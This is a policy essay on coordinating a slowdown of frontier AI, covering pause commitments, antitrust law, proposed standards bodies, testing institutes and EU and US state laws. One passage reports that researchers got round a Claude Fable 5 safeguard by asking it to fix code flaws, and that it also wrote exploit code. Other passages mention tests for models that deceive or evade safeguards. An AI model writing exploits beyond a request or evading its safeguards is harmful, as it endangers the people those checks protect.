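Sam Altman agreed within hours and matched the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expressed support. A few days later Altman disagreed that developers needed to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before they began to earn the public's confidence, The Free Press Journal reported. OpenAI already wrote safety cases before reinforcement learning runs that it expected to make a model significantly more capable, and he hoped other companies would do the same. He also said that pacing meant accepting slower progress than would otherwise be possible, but not stopping.

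Altman's position is sound for measures that one company can take alone, such as writing a safety case. But writing one does little to reassure a company that fears its rivals won't, and OpenAI too looked to the law for that reassurance. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, had already said that OpenAI wanted mandatory national requirements, with voluntary industry standards in the meantime. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that self-regulation was not enough, because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public.

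Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, doubted that the industry needed to slow down together. He has a point if each company can be trusted to delay its own dangerous models, but past experience gives mixed support for that trust. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* recalls that scientists restrained themselves after the 1975 Asilomar conference on then-new DNA technologies, but that Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max. AI developers' commercial position is closer to Boeing's. No developer paused training in 2023 when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in a letter that tens of thousands of people signed.

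Others suspected the motives of the companies calling for restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to go public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that heavy regulation would crush newcomers who could not afford to comply. A year earlier, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had similarly accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy". The technology journalist Reed Albergotti, however, judged Clark and Amodei sincere in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025).

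A company can sincerely believe in a danger and still profit from the remedy, so its sincerity doesn't show whom a rule favours. A fixed limit on capability stops the leader first and gives the others time to catch up, so a leader that accepts one gives up some of its lead. Expensive tests and audits favour large companies, which can afford them more easily. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the rules should cover only frontier developers. That would spare most start-ups, but a well-funded newcomer that reached the frontier in 2028 would still have to meet requirements that its established competitors had helped to write.

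### Four forms of commitment

Developers can bind themselves in several ways, and the choice affects how much their rivals can rely on a promise and how a court might treat it. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes a scheme that can take more than one of these forms. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it. Other developers are notified and pause work on similar models. The developers investigate the danger and resume work when the models meet defined safety thresholds.

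| Form | How it works | Main weakness | US antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One company decides to hold, as OpenAI did in September | The company can change its mind, and rivals may gain | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Conditional | A company says it will hold if others verifiably do | Each may wait for another to start | Rises if companies work out the conditions together |
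| Joint | Companies agree to hold under the same conditions | A member may cheat | Highest |
| Contractual | Each company signs separately with one auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | The auditor needs deep access and real power to stop work | Lower than for a joint agreement, but still significant |

A unilateral commitment can spread if it earns a reward. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects some candidates may name a practice mainly to show that they fit in. The mechanism also works better for a practice that requires little sacrifice than for giving up a finished product.

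In an essay on AI systems that build their own successors, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is". It thought a credible pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries, and agreement on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would decide.

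Binding conditional promises from both companies would solve the problem even in the version of the example where releasing alone is worth 9. If each company holds back only while the other does, and can see at once when the other stops, neither can release alone for long. Their choice is then between both holding back, for 8 each, and both releasing, for 4 each.

If the promises aren't binding, the prospect of future dealings can partly replace a penalty. A company that breaks its promise gains 1 on the current model (9 instead of 8), but if its rival never trusts it again, it loses 4 on every later model (4 instead of 8). If there is no known last model, the company should keep its promise as long as it values each model's payoff at least a fifth as much as the previous one's. A company that expected its next model to give it a permanent lead might not care about later payoffs at all. Fears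 of rapid self-improvement therefore make an agreement both more valuable and harder to keep.

The penalty could come from a contract with an auditor, under which each company would pay a deposit and lose it if it released a model without a pass. The deposit would have to be worth more than 2 in the example to deter release whatever the rival did. For a leading model, that might mean billions of dollars.

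### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law may prevent the stronger of these agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output. A promise by competitors not to develop or release their best products looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output.

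Ordinary cooperation on safety is much easier to defend. Developers could pay for joint research, write a common test protocol or warn one another about a new danger, while each decided for itself when to release. Holland & Knight thought a court would see a promise to slow capabilities together very differently from one to invest jointly in safety research while setting development timelines independently. A common rule that each developer must pass a safety test before release falls between the two. It resembles a product standard if any competent developer can pass by improving its safeguards, but looks more like a restriction of output if no available safeguard would pass, or if one company's failure also stops its rivals. The common limits on loss that OpenAI proposed in November come close to restricting output, because a model that reached the limit could not proceed until developers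 had made progress in monitoring AI.

The details that make an agreement effective also increase the legal risk. Felstead points out that clear commitments, duties to notify others, verification and consequences for defectors would all help prove that an agreement existed. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are more defensible, but he thinks they would still work like a coordinated restraint if one company's failed test forced another to pause.

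A good motive might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a test, because the harms from frontier AI could be catastrophic and would fall largely on third parties. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and suits by state attorneys general, who need not follow a lenient federal policy. These risks may deter a company from joining even an agreement that the courts would eventually uphold.

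In a footnote to his September essay, Amodei raised the possibility of government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) described this as a request to let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request a ruse. An American waiver would not protect the companies from competition law elsewhere, and *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) noted that they had nobody to ask for one in Europe.

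Narrower protection may be easier to obtain. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers partial protection for some joint work. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead suggested that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance placing good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The two agencies have since opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several respondents have asked them to protect safety work by AI developers. The agencies could specify in guidance which kinds of pause they would weigh under the rule of reason, though the guidance would not bind the states or private plaintiffs.

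Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption because it could become cover for ordinary collusion. He considers a statute the cleanest solution, though in June 2026 he thought it the least likely in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, they would be obeying the law, and the antitrust problem would largely disappear.

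## Choosing who writes the standard and runs the tests

Whether Congress imposes a threshold or developers agree on one themselves, someone has to write it down, run the tests and decide what counts as a pass. In June 2026 the US government forced two models off the market with none of this in place. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, put both under export controls, according to TechCentral. Researchers at Amazon had got round one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and in one case it also wrote code to exploit them. The government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets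 the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

Anthropic showed that less capable rival models could do the same thing, and complained that the negotiation to restore access had no rules or protocol. An agreed test might have settled the argument by comparing Fable 5 with models already on sale. But as TechCentral pointed out, the government would keep its export-control powers even with a standards body in place, so officials could still act outside any agreed process.

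Four kinds of organisation could write the standard, run the tests, or do both.

| | Industry-funded body | Statutory agency | Government testing institute | Formal standards organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Depends on its board, since the companies it tests pay for it | Independent of companies, less so of the president | Independent of companies, but ministers can redirect it | Many interests take part, but large companies can send more experts |
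| Technical skill | Can pay industry salaries | Has to recruit on government pay | Experienced testers, though some doubt the US institute's resources | Strong on managing risk, weaker on frontier AI |
| Speed | Could start in months and revise tests quarterly | Needs a law first | Already testing | About three years for a standard |
| Access to models | By agreement | By legal order | By agreement | None of its own |
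| Funding | Developers | Taxes, or fees set by law | Taxes | Membership fees and sales of standards |
| Power to block a release | None unless a law or contract grants it | Yes | None | None |

### The Hassabis proposal

The industry-funded design has received the most attention since 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US standards body for frontier AI. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he argued that AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain is probably only a few years away. He modelled the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokers under government supervision.

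The body would choose benchmarks to define which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that they deceive people or try to get round their safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with tests related to national security, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. The body would update its tests every quarter, Business Standard reported. Once the protocol had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States, even if it was built abroad or had open weights.

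Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a U.S.-led global AI watchdog. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and the open-source community. Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need to attract top researchers and pay for a lot of compute. He also wants it to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers mount, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within about a day.

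A review starting 30 days before release could have served as a release threshold, but it would have come too late to serve as a development limit. If Anthropic had submitted Mythos Preview 30 days before announcing it on 7 April, the review would have begun on 8 March, 12 days after the company's staff started using an early version. "Up to 30 days" is also a maximum, so a company that handed over its model three days before launch would have complied, even though testers could have done very little in that time.

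In the voluntary phase, Hassabis is counting partly on prestige, since an invitation to be tested would show that a developer mattered. This might attract a company that expects to pass, but one that expects to fail would have good reason to stay away. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, has argued, according to TechCentral, that similar international bodies such as the Basel committee on banking succeeded because ignoring them carried real penalties. He called the result of a voluntary system "only a suggestion, not a standard". Hassabis does plan to make the tests compulsory, but a private body can't close the US market to anyone, so it would depend on the government for its most important power.

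### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were working on their own version. OpenAI confirmed this on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

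The companies originally wanted a body with federal oversight. According to the journalist 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the reporting, the White House drafted an executive order to create one, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to reach a consensus within the industry first. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributed the plan's failure to a lack of support inside the administration.

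SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their voluntary safety commitments, and accredit auditors. It would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, or how it should share the work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that already tests some models. The planners did not expect Meta or many open-source developers to be in the first round, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

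The possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, but some of the people on the list had not heard from them. Two candidates for scientific adviser were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject well, but SAFA would need conflict-of-interest rules, because Barnes would be helping to write standards for tests that METR runs and Christiano would be helping to write standards for OpenAI.

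These details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan, and Stan had not independently verified them. SAFA's enforcement powers were still unclear in late September, and as of early December the companies do not appear to have announced a launch. If SAFA opens in early 2027, it will be too late to accredit the first auditors under the White House accord. Reuters reported that the accord's signatories agreed to hire those auditors by 31 December 2026.

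SAFA would also have competition. The accord's signatories, including Meta and Nvidia, agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, according to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. The Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded, is taking public comments until 21 December on a framework for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards. If each group defines a serious jailbreak differently, a company could choose a definition under which its model passes.

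### What FINRA has that the AI bodies lack

In July, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of them former US government AI officials, wrote in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the success of a FINRA-style AI regulator would depend on design choices being made at the time. They noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. That supervision is one of several reasons brokers obey FINRA.

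US law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expelled would lose its business. Firms pay the fines FINRA imposes because refusing could lead to expulsion. FINRA can also suspend firms and bar people from the industry. It writes and enforces rules, watches the markets daily for manipulation, licenses individual professionals and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

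The SEC approves FINRA's rules before they take effect, which makes it harder for members to write lenient rules for themselves. Firms that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to federal court. An AI developer whose model failed a test would want a similar right to appeal, especially if its competitors paid for the test.

Government supervision can also protect joint rules from antitrust suits. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that investors could not challenge stock exchanges' fixed commissions under antitrust law, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise those commissions. SAFA would have no such supervisor, so if it told its members to hold back a product, they would face the same legal risks as competitors making any other agreement.

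Hassabis's body would eventually have a power similar to expulsion, since a model that failed could not enter the US market. SAFA, as described in September, has no compulsory membership, announced penalties or government supervisor. It would resemble FINRA mainly in being an industry organisation that writes rules for its members.

Finding a supervisor would not be easy. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. Fortune also cited a Bloomberg report that the SEC would oversee the AI body. The SEC has experience supervising self-regulators, but no particular expertise in biological weapons or cyberattacks. Congress could give the role to another agency, but that would lose much of the time saved by starting with industry.

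A public promise to follow SAFA's rules might still have some legal force. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish companies that break their public commitments under the White House accord. The same argument could apply to SAFA's members, but not to developers that never joined.

### A federal agency with power to block releases

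In June 2026 Dario Amodei called for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs before airlines may use them. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the agency would have the power to block model releases from the day it opened, whereas Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews.

An agency would solve the problem of the two competing companies in the previous section. Neither would have to guess whether the other would release a model that had failed, because the agency could stop both from doing so. It could also demand access to models that a company would rather not share. But Congress would have to create the agency first, and the White House showed little enthusiasm. Krishnan, then its senior AI adviser, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines.

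Critics also worry about political control. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. The June shutdown supports his concern. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned afterwards that the government could use export controls against any company that became "inconvenient". But the administration ordered the shutdown under a law written for physical goods, and no published test limited its decision. A statute could require the agency to publish its tests, explain each decision and allow appeals to a court. Without a statute, the government can still act but has fewer obligations to explain itself.

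An agency needs expertise as well as the legal power to block releases. The FAA had the authority to keep Boeing's 737 Max on the ground, but it left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. An AI agency without enough researchers would have to rely on developers in the same way.

### Government testing institutes

Government institutes already have some of the necessary skill. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024 and gave it access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested models from both companies, including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. ITPro reported that the US government has pushed developers to submit models a month before release. However, the federal process under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary.

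Neither institute can fine a developer, force it to hand over a model or block a release. They report what they find, and the developer decides what to do. This makes cooperation easier, because a company risks little by letting them test its models. In the United States, however, CAISI belongs to the department whose secretary ordered the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer might hesitate to volunteer a model if it thought the results could lead to another such order.

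ETV Bharat reported that people in the industry doubt CAISI has enough expertise and money to examine increasingly complex models. The doubts may be justified, but some of the doubters are planning SAFA and have an interest in showing that the government can't do the job. If money is the main problem, Congress could increase CAISI's funding for much less than the cost of a new agency.

The institutes depend on politicians, although they don't rely on developers for funding. The UK's institute is close to the centre of government. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that the new vice-chair would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. In 2025 the UK and the US dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. The institutes' international network later did the same, which the UK government said reflected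 its evolving priorities. New priorities may not make the tests worse, but a coalition that relied on an institute to test for loss of control would want an assurance that ministers could not quietly cancel those tests.

### Formal standards organisations

ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, work on AI through a joint committee called SC 42. A national standards body or a committee proposes a new standard, and experts from several countries draft it. The committee discusses and revises the draft until there is broad agreement, and then the national bodies vote. At ISO, a draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The process usually takes about three years.

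In Europe, CEN and CENELEC work in a similar way, and their joint committee, JTC 21, develops their AI standards. Once they adopt a European standard, their national members must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The European Commission asked them for AI standards in May 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025. In December 2025, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) was still encouraging more groups to help prepare European AI standards.

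NIST, CAISI's parent agency, can move faster because it doesn't need an international vote. It published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, about 18 months after its first request for comments. The framework is voluntary and gives general advice on managing risk, but it doesn't set a threshold at which a model must not be released.

Both timetables are slow for frontier AI. If an ISO committee had begun work on a cyber threshold when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it would finish around April 2029. But OpenAI released Astra, its first Critical model, less than five months after GPT-5.5. ISO also reviews its standards only every five years, while Hassabis's body would update its tests about 20 times in that period.

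Formal standards are still useful for the parts of a safety framework that change slowly. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on risk management. The company frameworks were more specific about frontier AI. They had capability thresholds and triggers for evaluation, and some included outside testing, which risk-management standards rarely mention. But they often left out the definition of risk, the reasons for their thresholds, and how test results correspond to the likelihood and severity of harm.

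The formal standards were better at requiring companies to justify such choices and to check whether their whole system for managing risk worked. They also made top management ultimately responsible, with a separate body to oversee it, and required companies to set aside enough resources, which most of the frameworks left vague. But the standards were abstract and not designed for frontier AI, and committees updated them too slowly. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the standards with the frameworks.

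A coalition could divide the rules according to how fast they change. A formal standard could require every developer to state how much risk it accepts, explain how its threshold follows from that, and decide in advance what will happen if a model fails. A faster body could write the tests, set the passing scores, and revise both every quarter. An auditor could check a company against the formal standard for years without learning new duties after every release.

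### Capture and the burden on smaller developers

A body that regulates companies can come to serve their interests, which economists call regulatory capture. The risk is greater when the body depends on a few funders. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so few of them could damage its budget by leaving. If three AI companies shared SAFA's costs equally, any one of them could withdraw a third of its budget. Staff testing that company's model would know this, even if the board had an independent majority. Companies could reduce the pressure by committing their money several years in advance and giving up the right to withdraw it.

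Smaller developers worry about who writes the rules. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted the need for guardrails but objected to letting the largest companies decide who writes them. The FTC chairman has also described the companies' safety campaign as an attempt to shut out competitors through compliance costs, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*.

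Hassabis proposes exempting models from start-ups and universities that are not at the frontier. A newcomer would still pay the full cost of review as soon as its model reached the frontier. In an invented example, each review costs $20 million. Three large companies with revenue of $40 billion each submit two models a year, and two newcomers with revenue of $200 million each submit one. If every company pays for its own reviews, a large one spends 0.1% of its revenue on them and a newcomer spends 10%.

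The body could instead cover its $160 million budget with fees proportional to revenue. Each newcomer would then pay about $270,000, but the three large companies would supply more than 99% of the money. The fees fairest to small developers would therefore make the body most dependent on the large ones. Public funding or a legally required fee would avoid this conflict.

The definition of a frontier model can also favour the companies that help write it. A low threshold would subject more of their smaller rivals to testing, while one set just above a rival's model would leave a dangerous system untested. Technical experts with no stake in any developer should therefore set the threshold and publish their reasons.

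### The division of labour under each design

The designs give the main jobs to different people. In the table, the "standard" includes the threshold and the rules for testing.

| Design | Who writes the standard | Who runs the tests | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body | The body | The body, with federal agencies and National Laboratories | The developer at first; later the model must pass by law |
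| SAFA, as described in September | SAFA, though it has not announced a threshold | Outside evaluators, possibly with SAFA | The developer |
| Amodei's agency | The agency, within limits set by Congress | The agency, or evaluators it approves | The agency can block it |
| Government testing institutes | Each developer sets its own threshold | The institute, by agreement | The developer |
| Formal standards organisations | Committees write general requirements, and others set the level | Developers, evaluators or certifiers | The developer, unless a law or customer requires compliance |

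A coalition could split these jobs among several organisations. An industry-funded body could write the tests and update them quickly, while government institutes run the ones that require secret information about weapons or cyberattacks. An agency could then decide whether a model that failed may be released. Developers would pay for much of the technical work but would not pay the people who make that decision.

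Australia has proposed a similar separation. On 10 November 2026, its government announced plans for a regulator that would enforce mandatory safety rules for frontier developers, backed by significant penalties. The Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government has not yet specified which companies or models the rules would cover, or when they would take effect.

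## Writing the threshold into law

A mild law on model releases sets only a scope threshold and requires companies above it to file reports. A stricter law requires each company to set its own thresholds and penalises companies that ignore them. The strictest would forbid the release of any model that failed a specified test. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have laws under which large developers set their own thresholds. None of these laws requires a model to pass a specified test before release, although the European Commission can fine a company that refuses to withdraw a dangerous model.

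### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure, and can change the figure as training methods improve. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't specify a level of risk at which the developer must hold the model back.

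The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets companies set that level themselves, much as the Seoul commitments did. It covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each one, a company that signs the Code must define measurable risk tiers, based at least on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company also writes its own criteria, with a safety margin, for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. These criteria serve as a release threshold, because the company may develop, release or use the model only if the risk meets them.

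The main difference from Seoul is that a regulator reads the results. A signatory must give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time it places the model on the market. The report can be up to 15 business days late if the company acts in good faith and supplies an interim version. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, so a company can release a model on the day it files the report.

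Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still binds Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93 it can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Where "necessary and appropriate", it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

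### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model pretrained with 9 × 10^25 operations would exceed the threshold after another 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The law places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

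SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must include thresholds for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also explain how they use their test results when deciding whether to release a model. However, the law doesn't require them to hold back a model that crosses one of their thresholds.

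The force of California's law comes mainly from a provision that penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework. If a framework promises that the company will not release a model until its filters stop 95% of dangerous requests, and the company releases one whose filters stop 80%, the state's attorney general could sue. If the framework had promised only to "consider" how well the filters worked, the attorney general would probably have no case. The law therefore gives companies a reason to make vague promises. A company can also weaken a precise promise, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

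The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $600 million in annual revenue brings in every 15 hours or so. A fine of that size would not deter a company from releasing a valuable model, though a public lawsuit might.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this light approach on the grounds that policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safeguards and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. This argument suits a first law better than a lasting one, and the report agrees that California should not stop at SB 53. It recommends that the state strengthen outside evaluation, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Some of the report's contributors have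 since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the California emergency office that receives incident reports.

New York came closest to forbidding unsafe releases. The version of the RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's law. The ban did not define unreasonable risk with a number or test, so a company and a prosecutor could have disagreed about what was unreasonable. But it would have let the state challenge a release that the company's own framework allowed.

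Illinois's SB 315 passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. It follows California's model and adds a yearly independent audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with the law's framework requirements. A company with lenient thresholds could therefore pass the audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The table's figures for Illinois penalties and reporting deadlines come from a summary by Carahsoft, a government technology supplier.

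| Law | Scope threshold | Main duties | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty | Can officials stop a release on safety grounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Presumption above 10^25 operations | Evaluate and reduce systemic risks. Signatories also set risk tiers and report on each model | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | They don't approve releases, but can demand restriction, withdrawal or recall |
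| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report publicly on each new model | 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Similar to California's, plus registration | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (in stages from January 2027) | As in California | Similar to California's, plus registration and a yearly audit | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |

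In California and Illinois, the deadline falls to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, since developers will offer their models in all three states. The laws will also apply to more models over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

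### Two models from companies with $600 million in revenue

Suppose two companies each have $600 million in annual revenue. In 2028, when all these laws are fully in force, Company A releases a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and Company B releases one trained with 2 × 10^26. Both offer their models in Europe and in all three states.

| | Company A: 3 × 10^25 | Company B: 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
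| EU | Presumed systemic risk: notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, secure it, report incidents | The same |
| California | No duties under SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; publish a model report with a summary of its risk assessments; report incidents within 15 days |
| New York | No duties under the RAISE Act | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | No duties under SB 315 | Similar to New York, plus a yearly audit |

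If A's model were better at planning cyberattacks than B's, the states would still not regulate it, because they define a frontier model only by training compute and A's model used less. In Europe, the largest fine for either company would be about $18 million (3% of its $600 million revenue), or €15 million if that were worth more. If B's revenue were only $400 million, the three states would still require it to publish basic information about its model and report incidents, but not to publish a framework.

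Neither company needs anyone's permission to release its model. If B had signed the EU Code, it would have to judge the risks acceptable under its own criteria before release. If the Commission disagreed, it could demand that B withdraw the model, but by then people might have been using it for weeks.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government used laws written for exports to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026. Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick informed the company by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone.

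Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

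Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one working attack in the Amazon researchers' report. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The public evidence therefore comes mostly from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the flaw look minor.

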